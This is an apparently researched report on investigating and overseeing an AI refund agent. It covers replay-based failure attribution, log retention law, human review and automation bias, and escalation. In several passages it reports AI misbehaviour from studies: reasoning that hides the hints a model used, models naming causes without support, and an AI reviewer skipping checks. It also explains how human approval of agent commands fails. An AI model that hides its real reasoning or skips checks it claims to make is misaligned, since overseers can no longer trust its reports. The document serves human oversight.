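Most researchers in this field use the definition of a cause from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed case, replace the action at step t with the correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the case now succeeds, the error at step t was decisive. Often several steps pass this test, and then the earliest counts as the cause. If Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, τ is the original case and τ(t) is the case with step t corrected, the cause is

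t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

Correcting either the date at span 5 or the reply at span 7 would have saved the customer's refund, so the cause is the earlier error, at span 5.

An investigator can test this by replaying the case:

1. Load the model release, prompt and policy version named in the trace. Give the agent the tool results from the log instead of letting it call the real tools, which would return today's data and might pay out real money.
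2. Run the case several times without changes, to see how often the agent repeats the error.
3. Change one element, keep everything else the same, and run the case the same number of times. Then restore that element and change the next.

Suppose the agent refuses the refund in 14 of 20 unchanged runs. When the investigator enters the correct date at span 5, it refuses in none. It also refuses in none when the investigator leaves span 5 to the model but removes the socks from the order, so the second delivery date causes the error. A single run of each version would have proved little, because the agent grants the refund in 6 of the 20 unchanged runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an open-source tool, automates such comparisons. It has the model redo one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes.

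Reading the trace is quicker than replaying the case, but a reader can mistake something that accompanied the error for its cause. If the customer had written angrily, a reader might suspect that her tone had affected the decision, and could rule this out only by replaying the case with a polite message. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about why an agent failed should be backed by such a test.

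They also show that a replay can go wrong without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states partway through simulated tasks, restored each from an identical snapshot and compared the result with the original run. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs departed from the original, and at a failure rate of 20%, 20 did. The snapshots had omitted the position in the random-number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored it, all 24 runs matched. Comparing copies of the same snapshot with one another or checking the final outcomes would not have revealed the problem, because the copies agreed throughout and the outcomes did not change. An investigator should therefore compare a replay in which nothing has been changed with the original trace,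 step by step.

Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on the provider's computers, so the investigator compares rates over many runs. If the provider has withdrawn the 3 November release, the comparison tests a different agent. A retailer should ask how long old releases remain available and replay disputed cases before the provider withdraws the release involved.

What counts as the cause of an error becomes contentious when a person was supposed to catch it. Suppose the agent had only proposed the refusal and an employee had confirmed it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the agent's mistake is the cause because it came first. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later checker whose job was to catch the mistake. Two competent investigators could therefore read the same trace and blame different parties. The retailer can avoid this dispute by always recording both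 the original mistake and the missed check.

### Sorting the causes

Once the investigator has found the step, they can usually identify the kind of error by checking whether the step received correct information and whether it used that information correctly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent introduced the error by misreading the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps only copied it. When Guo and colleagues had a model make such checks wherever one step used another's output, it found the exact faulty step 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points more often on four sets of failures. A map showing only which steps depended on which brought no consistent gain.

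In the boots case, the order lookup and the policy search returned correct information, the model misused it, and the return-period check passed the mistake on. The same refusal could have had other causes:

| Cause | How it would appear in her trace | Change that would prevent the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy text | The agent retrieved version 14, but someone had typed "20 days" | Correct the text |
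| Failed retrieval | Version 14 was correct, but the agent retrieved the rules for sale items | Supply version 14 |
| Model error | The dates and the policy were correct, but the model counted from the wrong date | Correct the date the model chose |
| Faulty tool | The order lookup returned 24 October for the boots as well | Correct the tool's result |
| Human approval | An employee saw both dates and confirmed the refusal | Reverse the employee's decision |

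An investigator should consider all five rows before concluding that the model caused the error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs from a test of tool use and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

The trace also leaves out decisions that people made before the conversation began. The retailer's file already listed as a known failure that the agent miscounted orders in several parcels, and somebody still chose to let it handle those orders. An honest explanation to the customer would include that choice.

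### How well AI can do the diagnosis

Diagnosing errors by hand takes time. To build Who&When, the first benchmark for automated failure attribution, Zhang and colleagues had three experts find the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures of multi-agent systems. The experts needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per case. At that pace, the retailer would need more than nine hours to examine one day's 20 errors, although refund conversations are probably simpler than these cases. The experts were also unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

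In the original 2025 tests, the best method for identifying the responsible agent succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the exact step succeeded in only 14.2%. Some methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step. Accuracy fell as the logs grew longer and was almost zero for the longest.

Results have improved a great deal since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the highest reported scores on the full benchmark, with 72.3% for identifying the agent and 52.7% for the exact step. Its method first maps which earlier steps each step took information from. It then flags suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and picks the step whose correction would have led to success. With two other language models, the method found the exact step in 49% and 50% of cases.

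On 300 cases from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, the same method correctly identified the agent in 85.4% and the step in 80.3%. These cases are easier. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept those that then failed. Real failures often contain several mistakes. Even the simplest method, giving a model the whole trace and asking for the answer, found the step in 70% of Deng and colleagues' Pro cases but only 18% of the original ones. The score of 52.7% is therefore the better guide to natural failures. It may also understate what the method could do with a good log, because Who&When contains the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, nobody could reliably find the cause from such records.

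Cost matters if the retailer wants to examine every error. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reduced it by showing the model only the steps that contributed to the final result and replacing repeated text with references. In their main tests, this method found the exact step slightly more often than the most accurate of ten older methods, and the model processed 66% to 90% less text. They did not compare it with Deng and colleagues' method.

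A tool that is wrong about half the time can help investigators choose which cases to examine first, but the retailer should not rely on it to decide what to tell a customer. Zhang and colleagues found that even methods that were often wrong about individual cases correctly identified which agent in a system caused the most failures. If a tool traces 15 of the day's 20 errors to the delivery date, an engineer has a good reason to replay a few of those 15.

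The tool must also be allowed to answer that it cannot tell what the cause was. Zhu and Pu gave five models pairs of traces that looked identical but had different causes. When the traces were rich in other detail, two of the models named a single cause every time, despite instructions to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. When the researchers asked the models to rule out the alternatives first, GPT-5.5's unsupported answers fell from 88% to 39%, but those two models did not improve.

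### The agent's own explanation

If the customer had asked why the agent refused, it would probably have replied that the return period ended on 23 November. That answer would accurately repeat the result of the check but leave out the mistake. The model generates any later explanation anew from the conversation so far. It has no record of the computation behind its earlier choice beyond what it wrote down, so it may give a merely plausible reason, as an outsider would.

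Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This belongs in the log because it was written before anyone complained, but it can omit what mattered most. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions, but their reasoning almost never included the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek R1, adding hints to the questions. When the models used a hint, their reasoning included it only 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a retailer still cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether something is missing.

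Models are also bad at catching their own mistakes. *HPFA* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which language models had trouble finding errors in their own reasoning but could correct them once told where to look. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers gave models identical wrong claims, presented either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user or a tool. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when the claims seemed to come from a user or a tool. A retailer that uses AI to diagnose errors should therefore not ask the agent to review its own conversation.

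The written reasoning is most useful for suggesting what to test. If the agent wrote that it was counting from 24 October, the investigator can change that date in a replay and see whether the refusal disappears.

### How long to keep the log

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, so a lender has to work out for itself what its credit agent should record. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or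 national law, especially on data protection, sets a different period.

The refund agent has no such minimum. The limits on its logs come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. A company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR does not set a number of days. Refund conversations contain names and addresses, and sometimes mention an illness or a death in the family. Customers can ask the company for a copy of their data or ask it to delete the data, but the company may keep what it needs for legal claims. Deleting everything quickly is also risky, because the GDPR requires the company to be able to show that it followed the rules.

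Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest redaction and selective recording, among other measures, but have not established which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit. Zhu and Pu's results suggest that blanket redaction would not leave enough, since none of their models could find the cause of a natural failure without the content. The retailer can redact more selectively, because an investigator needs the dates, the policy version and the tool parameters to explain the refusal of the boots, but not the customer's name or address. The retailer can replace her identity with a code and store the key separately. The GDPR still treats such records as personal data, but a leak would do less harm. Free text is harder to clean, because a customer can mention an illness anywhere in a message and redaction software will miss some cases.

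Retention can also come in tiers, so that the most sensitive content disappears first. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| Age of the entries | What the retailer keeps | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | The complete trace | Complaints staff and investigators |
| 90 days to 2 years | Dates, sums, versions, tool calls and decisions, without names or messages | Investigators |
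| Over 2 years | Monthly totals for each type of error | Managers |
| Any age, if the customer has complained or sued | The complete trace, until the case closes | Staff who handle the case |

The last row matters because disputes can outlast any fixed retention period. Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot 86 days after the chatbot conversation, so a 90-day limit would have left the airline four days to save its record. The tribunal decided the case a year later. Once a complaint arrives, the retailer should suspend deletion of that trace, and a court may order the retailer to hand it over in a lawsuit.

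If the entries in the hash chain contain customers' messages, the retailer cannot delete a message without breaking the chain. It can avoid this by storing the messages elsewhere and putting only a hash of each one in the log. Someone could still recover a short message by hashing likely texts until one matched, so the retailer should add a long random string to each message before hashing it and delete the string along with the message. An auditor can then still verify the chain and see that a message existed, but nobody can read it.

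## Human review of the agent's work

The log helps the retailer explain an error after somebody complains, but many customers who are wrongly refused a refund never complain. To find those errors, the retailer needs people to review the agent's work even when there has been no complaint.

### Before, during and after the action

An employee can approve an action before the agent takes it, monitor conversations while they run, or check a sample of them afterwards.

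| Type of review | What the reviewer sees | What they can catch | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | One proposed action, usually a payment | A wrong payment, before the money leaves | Anything that needs no approval, such as a refusal |
| Monitoring during a conversation | Several live conversations, or alerts from them | An agent that repeats itself, an angry customer, a sudden surge in refunds | A polite, fluent, wrong answer |
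| Sampling afterwards | The complete trace | Wrong refusals, misread policies, errors that recur | Most individual errors, because most conversations fall outside the sample |

Approval and live monitoring would both have missed the error in the case of the customer with the boots. Her trace shows that refusals needed no approval, so no employee saw the decision. Someone watching live would have had three seconds to notice that the model had chosen the wrong date before it replied, and the reply was courteous and cited the right rule. A check afterwards could have caught the error, and the retailer could still have paid her. Approval makes more sense for large payments, since the retailer may never get the money back. The retailer could require approval for refusals too, but customers would then have to wait for an employee, and avoiding that wait was much of the agent's purpose.

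### How many errors a sample finds

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of the day's 2,000 conversations, chosen at random. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that the sample contains any error at all is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The reviewer will also overlook some errors. If they catch 44%, a rate taken from an experiment described below, the chance that they notice at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.44 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36%

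On average they catch 0.44 errors a day out of 20. If a check costs $6, as much as taking over a conversation, the retailer spends $600 a day to avoid about $26 in losses. The checks are far too expensive as a way to correct individual errors, but they are a reasonable way to measure how often the agent is wrong. In a week of 700 checks, the reviewer will find about three errors and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Three in 700 is 0.43%, which the retailer must divide by the catch rate to estimate the true error rate of roughly 1%. Reporting the raw figure would understate the error rate by more than half.

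Reviewers in the same experiment also objected to 10% of correct outputs. At that rate, the refund reviewer would flag about ten correct conversations a day, and only about one flag in 24 would be a real error. Someone therefore has to check the flagged cases again before the retailer counts them as errors or reverses any decisions.

The retailer can find far more errors with the same 100 checks if it uses them on conversations where errors are likely. Its file already lists orders that arrive in several parcels as a known failure. Suppose that 200 conversations a day concern such orders and contain 12 of the 20 errors on average, a rate of 6%, while the other 1,800 contain the remaining eight.

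| Conversations checked | Chance of noticing an error that day | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 36% | 0.4 |
| 80 split deliveries and 20 others | 89% | 2.2 |
| 100 split deliveries | 93% | 2.6 |

The last row has the best numbers, but a retailer that followed it would never review 90% of its traffic. The 20 other checks are meant to find faults nobody has thought of. They catch an ordinary error about once every 26 days, but if a mistyped return period made 10% of those conversations wrong, the reviewer would have a 59% chance of noticing on the first day. To estimate the overall error rate from a mixed sample, the retailer weights each group's error rate by its share of the traffic (0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0.44% ≈ 1%).

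Refusals also deserve more checks than their error rate alone would justify, because a wrong one leaves no payment that could expose it.

### How well people catch errors

The 44% comes from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which tested whether experts notice when an AI assessor is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale, and analysed 26 of them. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that the researchers had changed its scores.

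The raters caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's, whether the AI's score was correct (17% of ratings) or contained a planted error (21%). Keeping their scores was often right, because they had recorded them before seeing the AI's. But spotting a wrong refund refusal achieves nothing if the reviewer lets it stand, so the retailer should record what happens after each flag. Teaching quality is also more a matter of opinion than a delivery date, so refund reviewers may do better than 44%.

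Reviewers can miss an agent's errors even when they can read its trace instead of only a score. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once using the agent's ordinary display of steps and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

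The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

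For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and linked each item to the evidence in the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Their confidence in those mistaken judgements averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The study was too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but staff will probably feel that they find more errors with a better review screen, so a retailer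 that buys one should at least check that they do.

Assistance worked better in a study of court files. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles that the creditor wins because the person sued does not respond. Court staff have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller sum, and 32% needed corrected papers.

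Sixty-six law students then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the reviews came from students who had an AI tool that judged each requirement and quoted the relevant passages. These students were 6.0% more accurate (5.3 percentage points) and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those without the tool.

The court tool probably produced the better result partly because it quoted the original filings, and software confirmed that each quotation appeared in them. In the browsing study, the annotations relied on the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist repeated the mistake. The court tool was also more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements tested, so students using it could have improved just by agreeing with it. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some where unaided students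 got the answer right.

Review is harder when the policy allows more than one answer, for example on whether a pair of boots counts as "unused". Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 experienced analysts use a coding agent to evaluate a policy. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. These choices were not errors, since both options were defensible, but the results mean that an employee's written reasons for confirming a refusal are weak evidence of independent thought.

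### Automation bias and the irony of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A reviewer may confirm a refusal because the agent's reason sounds convincing, or not look for a problem because the agent has not flagged one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review the research and point out that seeing the machine's answer first makes this bias worse, because people then judge the case with that answer already in mind.

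Reviewers seem much less likely to catch a harmful action after approving many others. The largest test comes from programming, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in them, and the testers were not risking their own projects. Even so, a 5% catch rate is a strong argument against relying on people to approve one action after another.

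Anthropic found that people approve 97% of requests for single actions in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93% in March and warned of "approval fatigue". Most of these requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people engage more when they judge a whole proposal. A retailer might get better oversight by having an employee review a complete refund case than by having them approve its six steps separately.

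Many programmers eventually stop approving each step. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data show that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to monitoring. These figures concern coding, where the user can often test the result and suffers if it is wrong. Someone reviewing an agent's refund decisions gets no such feedback, and the customer bears the loss if a decision is wrong.

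A second problem, which takes longer to appear, is that operators who seldom intervene lose their skill and their sense of what is going on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as part of the "ironies of automation" in industrial plants and similar systems. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, yet the company still relies on them for the rare cases the system can't handle. The retailer's returns staff may know from experience that split deliveries cause trouble. After two years with the agent, some of them will have left, and their successors may never have decided a refund on their own.

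Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse because they produce more intermediate steps than anyone can follow, and approving those steps wears out the attention the job requires. Their position paper draws part of its evidence on agents from programmers' own accounts, so the size of the effect in customer service is unknown.

### When a check pays for itself

Checking a conversation pays when the probability that it contains an error is higher than *v*/(*s* × *c*), where *v* is the cost of a check, *s* is the share of errors that checks catch, and *c* is the cost of an uncorrected error. For a $6 check, a 44% catch rate and a $60 error, the break-even probability is 23%, ignoring the cost of correcting the error. At these figures, checking does not pay for the average conversation, which has a 1% probability of error, or for one about a split delivery, which has a 6% probability.

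Checking every split delivery becomes worthwhile if checks are cheaper. Suppose the review screen shows the delivery dates, the return date and the policy side by side, so that a check costs $1 and still catches 44% of errors. The break-even point then falls to 3.8%, and checking all 200 split deliveries costs $200 a day and saves about $317.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a more general version in which reviewers also choose how long to look. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). An error costs *R* minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and *c* minutes if they don't. Checking then pays only if the AI's error rate exceeds

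q† = κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold q† is 0.85%. When the risk of an error is above q†, a well-informed reviewer spends longer on work that is more likely to be wrong and stops when the remaining risk has fallen to q†. In the model, reviewers therefore spend less time checking as the AI improves, but the share of finished tasks that still contain an error stays at q† until the AI's own error rate falls below it. A company that wants fewer errors before then has to make checking easier.

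Reviewers who trust the AI too much look efficient. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes that errors are a tenth as common as they are saves about 12 minutes per task on checking, but the company loses 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra errors. The refund reviewers could easily make a smaller version of this mistake. If their manager tells them that the agent is right 99% of the time and they assume this holds for split deliveries, they underestimate the risk sixfold.

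Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers, which checked financial briefs that contained a wrong figure 30% of the time. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When they gave a rate of 3%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, and the AI looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews. An added instruction to treat such claims as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. This was a small experiment by one researcher on one model, with the cost of checking written into the instructions. It doesn't show how people would behave, but it applies more directly to a retailer that plans to have a second AI check the first.

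The same paper gives a rule for when to stop checking a type of request. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on that type is below q, the retailer needs about 3/q checks in a row without an error, or about 80 for a threshold of 3.8%. The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error, so the retailer should assign its most thorough reviewers to these checks.

### Conditions for useful review

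Reviewers need enough time. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment, but the Los Angeles court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds they examined. The unaided students, who had more than twice as much time, rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They also had fresh training and an explicit checklist, so time alone may not account for the difference. A retailer that sets an hourly quota for case reviews should still expect reviewers to meet it by looking less closely.

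Reviewers also need information that does not come from the agent, such as the courier's delivery dates and the policy text from its source in the case of the boots. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, which guards against anchoring and leaves a record of how often reviewer and agent disagree. This takes longer, and some evidence suggests that people dislike tools that make them think first, so the retailer may want to reserve it for a small share of cases.

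A reviewer who finds an error must have the authority to overrule the agent. An Air Canada employee recognised that the chatbot had misled Moffatt, but the airline still did not pay. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody who benefits from the work's approval should review it, such as a manager whose bonus depends on keeping refunds low. Reviewers without real authority can also be blamed for decisions they could not change.

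The retailer can test whether review works by planting errors for reviewers to find. Suppose it adds 50 altered traces to the reviewers' queue each month and they catch 22. Their catch rate is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 58%, and the retailer can use its own figure in the sampling calculation. Planted errors also give reviewers more to find, since a random sample of 100 conversations contains only one real error on average. If the retailer tests approvals this way, it must ensure that an approved error has no effect, as Anthropic did by altering only the text that its testers saw. Staff should know that such tests take place. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may start to use the data for performance reviews.

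Rotation helps with fatigue and loss of skill. Reviewers can spend part of each week deciding refunds without the agent to keep up the knowledge they need to judge its work. The drop in Anthropic's experiment after 50 requests suggests that reviewers should also change tasks within a shift, although nobody has established the right interval for refunds. Mitchell and colleagues drew their recommendations from earlier research and did not test them together on an AI agent.

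### Green's objection to oversight rules

In a 2022 article, the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems because they assume that people can provide this oversight. An agency can answer any objection to an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and neither the agency nor the vendor then has to show that the algorithm was fit for use. Green would instead require the agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would let the public examine that case before the system goes live.

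The experiments give Green's first criticism considerable support, especially where people approve one action after another. The court study is a counterexample, since reviewers with time, training and original documents found most of the serious defects. Green's second criticism applies modestly to the retailer. If it launches an agent it knows miscounts split deliveries and relies on reviewers to catch the errors, a 44% catch rate means most affected customers will still get the wrong answer, even if someone reviews every case. Fixing the date calculation or keeping those orders away from the agent would help them far more.

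### What the law counts as human involvement

None of the main legal tests sets a minimum catch rate. They ask what the reviewer knows and is able to do.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires of the human role |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems; from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring | People can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
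| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects; since May 2018 | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision really considers it |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing, jobs and healthcare; from 1 January 2027 | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision |

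Article 14 mainly binds providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness probably isn't enough, since the experts in the teaching-video study had been told to verify the AI's scores and still missed most of the planted errors. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

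Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A company cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve the output without properly reviewing it. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the oversight must be meaningful.

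The Court of Justice of the European Union broadened the reach of Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and left the lending decisions to banks, so it argued that it made no decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned two separate companies, but it suggests that a decision may still count as automated when the person who makes it nearly always follows the machine. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22, so companies should check the current text.

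California's privacy regulator has the most concrete definition. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. These duties cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a business's technology falls outside them only if its human reviewer meets all three conditions in the table. Consumers can generally opt out of significant automated decisions, but a business does not have to offer an opt-out if they can appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result.

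Refusing $140 for a pair of boots is almost certainly too minor for any of these rules. California, however, counts deciding who may pay in instalments as a financial service, and the EU treats creditworthiness assessments as high-risk. If the retailer's agent makes instalment decisions, an employee who confirms each one after seeing only the agent's conclusion would fail the California test, because they have no other information to analyse.

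## Passing a case from the agent to a person

Reviewers who sample finished conversations find a wrong refusal only after the customer has received it. Escalation can prevent the refusal, because a person decides the case while the conversation is still open. The retailer has to decide in advance what triggers the transfer, who receives the case, what that person needs to know, and what happens when nobody is free.

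### What triggers a handover

For the invented refund agent, the rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Test | Who receives the case | Deadline for a person to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | The customer asks for a person, in any words | Service desk | 3 minutes |
| Low confidence | The estimated probability of being right is below the threshold | Returns staff | 3 minutes |
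| Policy conflict | Two rules give different answers, or no rule applies | Returns specialist, who can have the policy corrected | Same day |
| Amount | The refund is over $200 | Employee with a higher spending limit | Same day |
| Distress | The customer is becoming angry, or mentions a death, an illness or money trouble | Staff trained for such conversations | At once |
| Legal threat | The customer mentions a lawyer, a court or a regulator | Complaints team, which also suspends deletion of the trace | Same day |

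Most of these triggers apply no matter how confident the agent is. A customer who threatens to sue should reach the complaints team even if the agent has applied the policy correctly.

An escalation rule that is easy to write down can be hard for a model to apply. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested whether models reading customer-support dialogues could judge if the agent's last reply had followed one such rule. The rule required the agent to escalate once a customer had raised the same unresolved request three times, counting rephrased requests but not messages that added new information. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, was right 56% of the time when given only the rule. Two strong reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were right 78% and 89% of the time. The paper's own tool splits the rule into narrow questions for the model and leaves the counting to ordinary code. With this tool,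 GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy rose to 82%, and another inexpensive model reached 91%.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent with a similar division of work. Signals from the conversation trigger a proposed handover, and fixed rules determine whether it happens, based partly on how often the agent has asked for clarification and how often the customer has asked for a person. Fixed rules are easier to test than a model's judgement. But a company can set them to require several requests for a person, when one explicit request should be enough.

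*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and sends them to the right team. A separate model checks for reasons to stop the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, and can direct the customer to a specialist team's phone line. More than 90% of the handovers it made were warranted (precision), and it made more than 90% of the handovers that were warranted (recall).

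The bank measured these rates on prepared trigger phrases, not on live customers, and precision depends heavily on how common distress is. If half of the phrases warranted a handover, a precision and recall of 90% would mean that the model flagged 10% of the harmless phrases. If 40 of the retailer's 2,000 daily customers were in distress, the same model would find 36 of them but also flag 196 of the others, so only about 16% of its handovers would be warranted. The false alarms would cost $1,176 a day, nearly as much as all of the refund agent's errors.

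The retailer would also need people to check whether its distress trigger works. When Atreya and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate conversations, its yes-or-no ratings matched those of the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time for qualities such as compliance and factual accuracy. For empathy and frustration, they matched only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

### From the trigger to the end of the case

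The reason for a handover helps determine who should receive it. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, an agent that declines to decide must give a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or the limit of its authority. Software records the category and sends the case to the appropriate person or group. A case with missing evidence might go to someone who can phone the courier, and one with a policy conflict to someone who can change the policy.

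The receiver also needs a note. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things it should contain: the original request word for word, the progress so far, the reason for the handover with its evidence, everything needed to resume the work, and suggested next steps. If the refund agent had escalated the case of the boots, its note might have read:

| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
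| Request | The customer's message in full; she wants $140 back for boots, order 58213 |
| Progress | Found the order and version 14 of the returns policy; has neither granted nor refused the refund |
| Reason | The order arrived in two parcels, and the return deadline depends on which date counts |
| Evidence | Courier's record: socks delivered 24 October, boots delivered 5 November. Warehouse record: boots returned 27 November |
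| To resume | Customer 7731 is logged in and waiting; no payment is pending |
| Agent's suggestion | Count from 5 November and pay the refund |

The suggestion comes last, and under its own label, to reduce the risk of automation bias.

Commercial products already pass on much of this. Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. But *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that these features don't show whether the employee has understood the case. The retailer can gauge this roughly by counting how often employees ask customers for information that is already in the note.

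The employee who receives a case must be able to settle it. An employee who can read the note about the boots but isn't authorized to pay $140 has to transfer the customer again, and the customer waits a second time. The retailer should give returns staff a spending limit that covers most of their cases and name a supervisor to handle the rest.

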